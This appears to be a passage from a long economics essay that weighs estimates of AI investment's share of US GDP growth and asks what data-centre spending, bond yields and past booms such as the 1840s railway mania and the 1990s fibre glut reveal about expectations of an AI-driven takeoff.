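A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. A category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25% adds one percentage point. Consumer spending, at 68% of GDP, needs to grow by only 1.5% to add as much. If spending in a category doesn't grow, it adds nothing, however large it is.

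The very high percentages come from dividing AI's contribution to growth by a small total. US GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. JPMorgan estimated that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth in that half-year, or 69% of the average. GDP grew at 4.3% in the third quarter, when the same 1.1 points would have been 26% of growth. The percentage would have been meaningless for the first quarter alone, because growth was negative.

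It is easy to confuse AI spending's share of GDP with its share of GDP growth. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reported that AI-related spending accounted for roughly 20% of US GDP. *Our Rate-Hike Economy* (Richter, 2026) puts all private fixed investment, including housing, at only 19% of GDP, so the 20% was presumably a share of growth.

Data-centre investment is a much smaller share of GDP, though its size depends on the definition. Epoch AI's 1.4% estimate for early 2026 includes data-centre construction, networking equipment and only the computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, counts data centres and all computers and communications equipment, and gets about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Of that 2.5%, 1.3 percentage points are above trend.

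### The competing estimates

The 92% also comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, who calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for that share of growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He did not subtract imports, and he did not think the economy would have stopped growing without the investment. The research firm Evercore ISI got 70% for the same months, also without subtracting imports, so the 92% looks high even for a figure that includes them.

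The 39% comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) added up investment in hardware, software, research and data centres over the first three quarters of 2025. Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), which compares several such estimates, reports that this investment contributed between 0.48 and 1.30 percentage points to growth each quarter. The average was 0.97 points, on growth of about 2.5%. For the whole year, Carson Group's *AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data* gives 0.80 points, or 36% of growth.

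Peerlabs also lists estimates that subtract imports, by the investment research firm MRB Partners, the economics writer Joseph Politano and Goldman Sachs. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), has the most detailed figures. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) of the bank ING also gives an estimate for 2026, which compares GDP with a year earlier.

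Where the table gives two figures, the first is before subtracting imports and the second is after.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Points of growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information equipment, software | No | – | 92% |
| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | AI-related investment | Both | – | 70%; about 20% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First nine months of 2025 | Hardware, software, research, data centres | No | 0.97 | 39% |
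| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information equipment, software | Yes | About 0.4 | 15–20% |
| Carson Group | 2025 | IT equipment, software | No | 0.80 | 36% |
| MRB Partners | 2025 | AI-related investment | Both | 0.9; 0.4–0.5 | 40%; 20–25% |
| Politano | 2025 | AI-related investment | Yes | 0.2 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI-related investment | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
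| Soto and colleagues | 2025 | Software, computers, data centres, power | Both | 0.80; 0.52 | 36%; 24% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centres, power | Both | 1.18; 0.73 | 56%; 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software; data centres in the second figure | Both | – | 44%; 36% |

The gross estimates for most or all of 2025 agree quite well, at 0.8 to 1 point. Subtracting imports reduces them to between zero and half a point. (Carpinelli and colleagues give a share of around 20%, but their rounded quarterly figures work out at 15%.)

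Carpinelli and colleagues also added up what American technology industries produced instead of what their customers spent. By this measure, those industries accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025. Unlike investment, this measure includes services sold from existing data centres, but it also includes a lot of ordinary computing.

### How the Federal Reserve economists get 0.73

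Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reported that AI spending added 0.73 points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and that net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. A reader could easily conclude that the true contribution was 0.73 − 0.45 = 0.28. But the quarterly data that the Federal Reserve published with the estimate show that the 0.73 already includes the subtraction:

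0.53 (software) + 0.59 (computers) + 0.03 (data centres) + 0.03 (power) − 0.45 (net computer imports) = 0.73.

The same data go back to 2022. All figures are percentage points of annualized growth.

| Period | Software | Computers, data centres and power | Net computer imports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, average | 0.32 | −0.03 | +0.05 | 0.34 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.42 | 0.57 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
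| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.59 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.09 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.12 | 0.63 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.53 | 0.65 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

Subtracting imports makes the most difference to the estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025. *AI Investment Shines in a Sluggish Economy*, in Barron's, credited AI equipment alone with a full percentage point of growth that quarter, more than two thirds of the total. Soto and colleagues estimate that all their categories together contributed only 0.14 points after subtracting imports.

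Software accounts for most of the 0.73 points but has the weakest connection to AI. It contributed 0.31 points in 2025, about the same as the 0.32 it contributed in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until 30 November 2022. This method counts 0.34 points as "AI" before the boom and 0.52 in 2025. The increase of 0.18 is a better estimate of what changed than the full 0.52, although some software spending in 2025 may have switched from older products to AI.

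The import adjustment is also approximate. Trade statistics don't show whether an imported computer went to a business or a household, so Soto and colleagues subtract only a fraction of computer imports, based on capital goods' share of combined capital and consumer goods imports. Servers are clearly capital goods, so this probably subtracts too little. The calculation also leaves out semiconductors imported separately.

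### What the accounts blur

The national accounts have no category for AI. The computer category includes office machines as well as AI servers, and the power category includes lines and plants that serve factories. Communications equipment, which Soto and colleagues leave out, includes both data-centre networking equipment and mobile phones. Subtracting the pre-2023 trend removes much of the non-AI spending, but the trend becomes a less reliable estimate of that spending each year.

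Companies also buy imports early to avoid tariffs, which can make imports jump one quarter and fall the next without any change in how much AI capacity companies want. In early 2025 American companies stocked up before new tariffs, and computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236%. In late 2026 data-centre builders bought solar equipment ahead of a 15% tariff due on 4 December, according to Kommersant. Imports don't give much advance warning of investment either. Econbrowser's *Does Slowing AI-Related Imports Mean Slowing Investment?* found no clear link between investment in one quarter and imports in the quarter before.

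Within a month, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of annualized growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) reports that consumption contributed 2.78 points, fixed investment 2.10, inventories 1.64 and government 0.97, while net exports subtracted 3.21. It cites these figures to support its claim that AI powers 65% of growth. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips, so their net contribution was close to zero.

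Zero is probably too low for that quarter, because some of the imported computers may have gone into its large addition to inventories. A server in a warehouse counts as inventory and becomes fixed investment only when its buyer takes delivery. Subtracting all the imports from fixed investment alone would then remove equipment that was never counted there.

Price estimates also affect the result, because the growth figures are adjusted for inflation. The revision raised growth by 0.6 points before adjusting for inflation and by 0.9 points after, because measured prices had risen less than the bureau first estimated. New data on software prices may have been one reason. Computer prices, meanwhile, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.

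### Stock-market gains and displaced investment

AI also raises GDP through the stock market, because shareholders spend some of their gains. This wealth effect could be larger than the effect of the construction. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025. That is about 0.7 points of GDP growth, though far from all of the new wealth came from AI shares.

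Knightley calculates the wealth effect since late 2022. Household financial assets rose by $33 trillion, and if people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, they spend about $500 billion more. Spread over three and a half years, that is $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. He attributes the whole rise in assets to AI, which overstates AI's contribution. But economists usually define a wealth effect as extra spending in every year the wealth lasts. If the 1.5 cents is a yearly rate, annual spending is now $500 billion higher, or about 1.5% of GDP.

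Simple accounting also assumes that the money, workers and materials would otherwise have stood idle. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*, says "you can’t just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged." Furman finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of factories fell by 22% and of offices by 13%. Some of the decline has other causes. Knightley points to high mortgage rates, in the case of housing, and to the end of a subsidised boom in chip factories. But data centres also compete for builders and push up interest rates, so some of the growth credited to AI would have happened elsewhere in the economy.

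Furman tried to allow for this with the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy. He compared actual investment with a world in which data-centre spending had followed its old trend, and assumed that 75% of the extra was imported. Spending 1.3% of GDP above trend then leaves about

1.3% × 25% ≈ 0.3% of GDP

produced at home, and in the simulation GDP was also about 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026. Adding the stock-market boom doubled this to 0.6%. These are effects on the level of GDP, built up since mid-2024, so data-centre spending by itself added less than 0.2 points a year to growth. The estimate is lower than that of Soto and colleagues mainly because Furman leaves out software and counts only spending above trend.

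In the model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after if the construction stopped and the stock gains disappeared. This is only one model, and it assumes that a bust would lower growth as much as an equal boom would raise it, which may not be true of financial markets. Still, the result suggests that the American economy depends on AI investment much less than the 92% figure implied.

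### Telling construction from takeoff

Economic growth from building data centres reflects spending on inputs. Most of that spending already appears in companies' capex figures, so the growth adds almost no new evidence of a takeoff. A takeoff should eventually appear as growth in output that extra equipment and labour can't explain.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth left after accounting for growth in capital and labour, while labour productivity is output per hour worked. Data centres add to the capital stock and so can raise labour productivity, but their effect on TFP is uncertain (St. Louis Fed, 2026).

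Suppose capital accounts for 40% of production and labour for 60%, and that in one year capital grows by 5% and hours worked by 1% (the numbers are invented). Those inputs explain growth of

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%.

If output grows by 2.6%, TFP hasn't risen, and output per hour has risen by 1.6% only because the country has more machines. If output grows by 5.6% with the same growth in inputs, TFP has risen by 3%, and something has made the machines and workers much more productive. According to BEA (2026), US TFP grew by an average of 0.65% a year between 1997 and 2024, while additional software capital contributed 0.20 points a year to growth. Several years of 3% TFP growth would therefore be far outside recent experience. But these accounts stop in 2024, so a takeoff would show up in them late.

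Productivity data by industry is available sooner. Soto and colleagues compare industries with high exposure to AI, such as finance and professional services, with less exposed ones, such as construction. They find that the gap in labour productivity growth widened from 0.3 percentage points at the end of 2024 to 1.3 in early 2026. This is consistent with AI starting to raise productivity, but the gap was 1.8 points in early 2019, when AI can't have been the reason. They conclude that the economy is still in a "buildout phase". A gap of 3 or 4 points that lasted for a couple of years would be much stronger evidence of an effect from AI.

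Sales of AI services are also output, but not all of them add to GDP. A household's ChatGPT subscription does, because it counts as consumption. But when a bank pays a lab $100 to process loan applications, the $100 is a cost of producing the bank's own services, so GDP rises only if the bank or its former employees then produce more. A training run can count as investment in research, so rising spending on AI research adds to GDP whether or not the research succeeds.

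Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the investment did. They calculate that a rack of 72 GPUs costs $4.5 million to deploy and could rent for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, paying for itself in about a year. But those rents are based on large clouds' list prices and assume that customers use every GPU. At $5.86 per GPU-hour, the October 2026 rent for a similar Nvidia chip, the rack would earn $3.7 million a year. AI cloud revenue was about $56 billion in the third quarter, less than a third of the average quarterly capex the big four planned for 2026.

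Foreign demand doesn't show a break either. American exports of computer services, which include AI sold abroad, grew 15% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Knightley, up from the 11% that Carpinelli and colleagues report for the third quarter of 2025. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because only Knightley's is adjusted for inflation.

GDP could also miss part of a real takeoff. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI let a law firm do the same work for half the fee, and the price index missed the cut, the firm's measured output would fall by half. Data on employment, the number of cases handled and prices for specific services would help catch such errors.

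The clearest evidence that the use of AI is driving growth would come if companies stopped increasing their spending on data centres and output per hour in the industries using AI kept accelerating anyway. Construction would then add nothing to growth, even if the companies were still spending $840 billion a year, so the growth would have to be coming from the use of AI.

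## What the spending implies about investors' expectations

Building data centres adds to growth whether or not the AI inside them proves useful, but the spending might still reveal what the people paying for it expect. The hyperscalers' planned spending through 2027 would roughly pay for itself if cloud revenue kept growing at its 2026 rate for two more years and then held up. Companies could therefore justify spending this much without expecting AI to transform the economy, contrary to a common argument.

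The argument is most persuasive for insiders. Alphabet and Meta build their own frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon work closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, so their managers may see a model months before the public does. Unlike most forecasters, they also lose money if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that no earlier AI boom came close to this scale. The most ambitious project of the 1980s, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, which is about what the four companies together plan to spend every six hours in 2026.

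But if managers see models six months before release and their servers last five years, that early look covers only a tenth of the servers' life. Oracle and the neoclouds are also building heavily, though they have no frontier lab of their own.

Insiders also seem to be forecasting ordinary growth in public. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in 2027 and 2028, about as fast as now, and Oracle expects its capital spending to fall in fiscal 2029. A company that expected a takeoff by then would presumably want more computing power. But managers may be more cautious in public than in private, because investors punish them for missing a forecast.

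### The revenue needed to pay for $1 trillion of equipment

Suppose companies buy $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years, and they want a return of 10% a year. The yearly gross profit they need is the same as the payment on a five-year loan at 10%:

$1,000 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $264 billion.

Gross profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before the cost of the equipment. If running costs take 40% of revenue, leaving a margin of 60%, the companies need

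$264 billion ÷ 0.60 ≈ $440 billion

of revenue a year for five years. The table changes one assumption at a time, then several together.

| Assumptions | Gross profit needed per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year life, 10% return, 60% margin | $264 billion | $440 billion |
| Three-year life | $402 billion | $670 billion |
| Six-year life | $230 billion | $383 billion |
| 5% return | $231 billion | $385 billion |
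| 15% return | $298 billion | $497 billion |
| 40% margin | $264 billion | $660 billion |
| 80% margin | $264 billion | $330 billion |
| Three years, 15% return, 40% margin | $438 billion | $1,095 billion |
| Six years, 5% return, 80% margin | $197 billion | $246 billion |

The revenue the companies need depends much more on how long the chips last and on the margin than on the required return. If Michael Burry is right that chips last three years instead of six, the companies need 75% more revenue.

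AI cloud services were bringing in about $224 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, roughly half of the $440 billion. The whole cloud market was bringing in about $670 billion a year, but much of that pays for older equipment and ordinary computing, so the increase in revenue is a fairer comparison. If the market keeps growing by 55% a year, its annual revenue will rise by about $940 billion in two years. At $440 billion of annual revenue per $1 trillion of equipment, that would pay for about $2.1 trillion of equipment, slightly more than the $1.9 trillion hyperscalers are expected to spend in 2026 and 2027. If the growth rate halves, the extra revenue will pay for less than $1 trillion.

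This is a rough test. Some cloud revenue comes from labs spending their investors' money, and the cloud figures leave out advertising, which is where Meta earns its return. Buildings also last much longer than five years. The revenue needed also rises as equipment accumulates, because companies that spend $1 trillion every year will eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use, which requires revenue of $2.2 trillion a year.

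Even revenue of $2.2 trillion is small compared with the wages that employers pay worldwide, which total about $50 trillion a year according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). If customers pay AI companies half the value of the work AI does for them, revenue of $440 billion requires AI to do work worth about 2% of the world's wages, and revenue of $2.2 trillion requires about 9%. Investors have to believe that demand will grow quickly for several more years, that competition won't destroy margins and that chips will stay useful for about five years, but not that AI will automate most jobs or do its own research.

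Some of them may believe in a takeoff anyway, and a small probability is enough to affect their decisions. Suppose $1 trillion of equipment would bring in $300 billion a year in an ordinary market and $3 trillion a year in a takeoff (both figures are invented). The company needs $440 billion on average, so it breaks even if the chance of a takeoff is

(440 − 300) ÷ (3,000 − 300) ≈ 5%.

A company could therefore build knowing it would probably lose money. Its spending would look the same as that of a company that saw no chance of takeoff but expected $440 billion in ordinary revenue.

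In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth*, the finance economist Jessica Wachter works backward from the investment to how much more productive the companies must have become to justify it. She then applies that productivity to the equipment to estimate the effect on GDP. The calculation assumes the companies are right, so it can't test whether they are, and Wachter accepts that they could be making a mistake.

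### What investors who expected full automation would spend

Epoch AI has built a model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), of how much the world should invest if AI will eventually be able to do every job. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes it in three parts.

The first part turns money into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Leaving aside physical limits such as heat, effective compute C changes each year by

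C × (growth in S) + I × H × S − δ × C,

where S is software efficiency, I is investment in new hardware, H is the computing power a dollar buys and δ is the share of hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete, about 30% a year. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware improves only new purchases. Research raises both kinds of efficiency. For software,

growth in S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ,

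where R is research spending, θ sets how productive research is and λ sets how strongly progress responds to extra money. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Expanding quickly is expensive in the model, because the cost of new hardware rises faster than the amount bought.

The second part converts training compute into the share of jobs AI can do, which the model treats as a long list of tasks. Between a starting level and the level needed for full automation,

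share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(training ÷ start) ÷ log(full ÷ start),

where f₀ is the share AI can do at the start. A model can also do somewhat harder tasks if it gets more computing power when it runs. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks and full automation needs a million times more training compute (invented figures). Each tenfold increase then automates another 15% of tasks.

The last part combines human and AI work with capital to produce output:

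output = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ.

K is ordinary capital, F is a fixed resource such as land, A is a constant, and α and μ are the weights on capital and land. T is the total amount of work done, and it depends on a parameter ρ that controls how far plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. Potlogea and Ho give its default value as −0.65. Suppose AI does ten times as much work on half of all tasks, while the other half stays the same because workers can't switch. Total work then rises to only

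(0.5 × 10^(−0.65) + 0.5)^(1 ÷ −0.65) ≈ 2.1 times

its old level. Even unlimited AI work on those tasks would raise it to only 2.9 times.

An imaginary planner then chooses how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, maximizing people's welfare over all future years. The planner values future consumption less than present consumption and values each extra dollar less as people get richer.

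Even with those bottlenecks, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The big four's capital spending that year was $413 billion, about a sixtieth as much. The planner invests so heavily because the potential gain is most of the $50 trillion now paid to workers, so achieving that gain even a year earlier is worth a great deal.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the planner more cautious. Initial investment barely changed when they assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. When they also assumed a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still nearly 40 times what the big four spent.

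On its face, this is evidence that investors don't expect full automation soon. Physical shortages can't explain the whole gap, because Nvidia's customers were asking for only about 18% more than it could deliver. Buyers who thought they should be spending 40 times as much would have asked for far more.

The model may also be wrong. Epoch AI's announcement post, *GATE* (2025), calls the default result unrealistic and advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions. In a podcast episode about the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts were astonished by its default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027. Potlogea and Ho also think it is far too aggressive. The model assumes that software can replace people in physical jobs without robots, and it leaves out the time companies take to adopt new technology. But it is conservative in other ways, because it includes no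 general technological progress outside AI and allows a software intelligence explosion only if the whole economy grows absurdly fast.

For judging investors' beliefs, the most important flaw is that the planner counts every benefit to society, while a real company counts only what it can charge for. A company might expect a takeoff and still limit its spending because it expects competitors to drive prices down to cost, or governments to tax the profits or restrict the technology. The gap is therefore fairly good evidence that today's spending doesn't prove a belief in takeoff, but weaker evidence that investors have ruled one out.

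Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, raises the opposite possibility. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may invest more than is good for society in order to secure a future monopoly.

### How two companies can both overspend

Sarma and colleagues also point to the fear of losing a race to transformative AI. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their report, and researchers checked and revised it.) A race for an ordinary market can be just as expensive.

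Suppose two companies compete for a market that will produce $400 billion of gross profit regardless of how much they spend. Each can spend $100 billion or $200 billion. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally. If one spends more, it gets 80%. The table shows each company's profit after subtracting its spending, in billions of dollars.

| | B spends 100 | B spends 200 |
|---|---|---|
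| A spends 100 | A: 100, B: 100 | A: −20, B: 120 |
| A spends 200 | A: 120, B: −20 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If companies A and B each spend 100, each makes 100. But if B spends 100, A earns more by spending 200. If B spends 200, A breaks even by spending 200 and loses 20 by spending 100. The same is true for B, so both spend 200 and earn nothing. They do this without expecting a takeoff, or even a market that grows when they build more.

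The result depends on how much of the market the bigger spender gets. If its share were two thirds instead of 80%, spending 200 against a rival's 100 would earn only 67, and both companies would hold back. With these numbers, the race starts when the bigger spender gets more than 75% of the market. AI may not be that kind of market, since many customers use several models and can switch easily. But companies may still race if they fear it will become one.

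*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* quotes Satya Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, was then one of the largest builders, as predicting that "there will be overbuild" because "everybody's going to race".

If one company dropped out, its rivals' reaction would help distinguish a competitive race from a shared belief in takeoff. Rivals that had mainly been defending their market share could spend less, but they would keep building if they each expected a takeoff. None of the big four has yet made a cut large enough to test this.

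Some companies may also be spending because they have spare cash and few good alternatives, which would lead them to accept a lower return. However, cutting the required return from 10% to 5% lowers the revenue that $1 trillion of equipment must generate by only about 12%. This explanation also doesn't apply to the labs, which rely on outside investors.

Forecasts and budgets can also support each other. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. A forecast like that helps a lab raise money and sign contracts for computing power, and observers may then cite those contracts as evidence for the forecast.

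Most large companies' budgets do not reflect the builders' beliefs about AI. Yu and colleagues found that 11% of S&P 500 companies had built AI deeply into their business by 2025, but that companies using more AI did not have significantly higher capital spending. This is only weak evidence about what these companies expect, because most of them can rent computing power instead of buying it.

### Should a coming takeoff raise interest rates?

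Bond investors' expectations may be easier to infer than those of AI companies, because bond investors don't have to keep up with rivals or fill data centres. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected a takeoff soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

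In a simple version of the standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect growth of 10%, and to 8% if they expect growth of 2% and a 5% yearly risk of extinction.

Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were far below that level. Chow and colleagues concluded that either a takeoff was unlikely in the next few decades or markets were badly wrong about it. The yield on inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% when they wrote to about 2.5% in 2025, and high mortgage rates were still holding back housebuilding in 2026. But similar bonds yielded about 4% in 2000, and government borrowing and the data-centre boom itself can also push rates up. The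 increase is therefore very weak evidence that investors have come to expect a takeoff.

Low rates are also compatible with a fairly high probability of takeoff. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in ten years and stay there. If they were certain of the jump, the 30-year rate in the model above would be 8.3%. But a bond's price averages over both possibilities, and the bond is worth much more if growth stays at 2%, so a 20% chance raises the rate only from 3% to 3.6%. Even a 50% chance raises it only to 4.7%. Low rates are therefore good evidence against a confident consensus that takeoff is coming, but not against a sizeable minority of investors expecting it.

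Other economists doubt that takeoff would raise rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth brings medicines that don't exist yet, for example, people may want to save until they can buy them.

In a paper reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Unlike the simple model, which treats everyone as a single average person, his allows people to differ. AI could make the average person much richer while many workers lost their wages, and people who fear that outcome want safe savings. If Maresca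 is right, low interest rates are about as likely with a takeoff coming as without one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in interest rates may be more revealing than their level. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields around 18 model releases in 2023 and 2024. They averaged the changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, so that unrelated news would tend to cancel out. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower. Yields on inflation-protected and corporate bonds moved similarly. The fall seemed to begin before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

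In their model, extinction and unlimited abundance affect bonds in the same way because both make money useless. They calculated that the average AI model release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of either outcome by 0.132 percentage points, lowered expected growth by 0.132 points divided by γ, or did some of both. On that reading, investors took a takeoff seriously, but the average release slightly lowered their expectations.

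The timing of the releases is a reason for doubt. The 18 models came out on 17 dates, and 17 periods of 31 trading days total 527 days, more than the roughly 500 trading days in two years, so many of the periods overlap. Three releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, during a bond rally that took the ten-year yield from about 5% in October to below 4% by the end of the year. Falling inflation and hopes of lower central bank rates are a more obvious cause of that rally than the three releases.

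A larger version of the study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), answers part of this objection. It covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields still fell, and the result passed several statistical tests designed for small samples. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to the earlier version, also describes the average fall as robust.

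That pattern makes disappointment a poor explanation. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author, also questions the pessimistic reading. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* suggests two other reasons good news about AI might lower yields. People may save more as a precaution, as they plausibly would in Maresca's model. Or they may expect faster growth to improve government finances, which would make government bonds safer.

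Andrews and Farboodi argued in 2025 that greater uncertainty about growth did not explain the fall, but their model had one average investor, so it couldn't capture the fear of losing a job while others get rich. Their results are decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI progress. The direction of the change doesn't show whether they expect a boom, a disaster or upheaval in between.

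Share prices could help show how much growth investors expect, because in Andrews and Farboodi's model the price of a risky asset relative to a safe one depends on expected growth but not on the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. But the shares of AI companies would be a poor test. They can rise because investors expect those companies to replace workers slightly more cheaply, which could be very profitable without making the economy grow much faster.

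## What earlier investment booms show about false signals

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money if customers adopt it more slowly than planned. This happened with British railways in the 1840s and American telecoms in the late 1990s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has studied both booms, and the British figures in the table come from his 2012 paper, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*.

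| Boom | Money invested | Share of one year's GDP | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mines and loans abroad, 1820s | £43 million | Just over 10% | Almost everything lost |
| British railways, 1830s | £70 million | About 13% | Better returns than government bonds |
| British railways, 1840s | £180 million | About a third | Dividends of about 2.8%, not the 10% they hoped for |
| British railways, 1860s | £180 million | About 20% | No comparable estimate |
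| US long-distance fibre, 1996–2001 | About $100 billion | About 1% | Many bankruptcies |

(Another paper by Odlyzko puts the 1840s boom at only 15% to 20% of GDP, perhaps because it counts fewer years.)

Only one of the four booms with a known result paid its investors well, a crude base rate of one in four. The rate rises to one in three without the 1820s boom, which was not mainly about infrastructure. Historians also tend to write about booms that ended badly, so the table probably leaves out some that paid off. A reasonable starting estimate seems to be a 25% to 50% chance that a boom of this kind pays what its investors expect.

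### British railways in the 1840s

The railways of the 1830s were paying good dividends by 1844, when investors began to buy shares in new ones. A buyer typically put down a small deposit, such as £1 on a £20 share, and had to pay the rest when the company needed it for construction. Share prices peaked in mid-1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts peak spending at 7% of GDP, or half of all investment in Britain. Furman puts American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP.

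Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway line, and companies built only half of it by the early 1850s. Approvals fell from 4,538 miles in 1846 to eight in 1850. Even so, companies spent more in 1850 than in any year before 1845, because a finished line would earn at least a small return, unlike an abandoned one. Anyone who judged investors' confidence by construction spending would have noticed the decline about two years late.

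Few investors wrote down a revenue forecast, so Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, works out what they must have expected from the size of the planned network and the profits they hoped for. Revenue needed to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by 1852 at the latest, or by about 39% a year. It grew by 14% a year, which would be a success in most industries, but the £15 million it reached in 1852 was only about a quarter of what investors needed.

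Railway enthusiasts were nearly right about the eventual size of Britain's network. They expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway by about 1850, and Britain had about 24,000 in the early 1920s. Revenue also passed the £60 million they had hoped for, and was £109.4 million in 1905.

Almost all the money for the railways came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares rose to £120, then fell to £20. Economists still dispute whether these investors were irrational, but they had a respectable forecasting method. Surveyors called "traffic takers" counted the existing traffic on roads and canals and used it to predict a railway's revenue. Their forecasts were very accurate in the 1830s but failed badly in the 1840s.

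### The internet that doubled every 100 days

Traffic on the American internet doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996. After that, executives at UUNET, WorldCom's internet network, kept talking about doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, that they mostly meant the capacity of UUNET's own network.

Others turned this into a claim about all internet traffic. According to an earlier message from Odlyzko, the software company Inktomi credited the claim to UUNET's Mike O'Dell, and the US Department of Commerce cited Inktomi in an April 1998 report. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) found that the report also based the claim on a phone interview with someone at the market research firm JD Power. Commerce officials then repeated the claim in speech after speech. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, which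 was building a fibre network, told financial analysts that the supply of fibre couldn't possibly meet demand, because traffic was doubling every three or four months. More than a dozen companies built networks because they believed the same thing, according to Neowin's *wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*.

Doubling every 100 days means growing

2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.6-fold a year.

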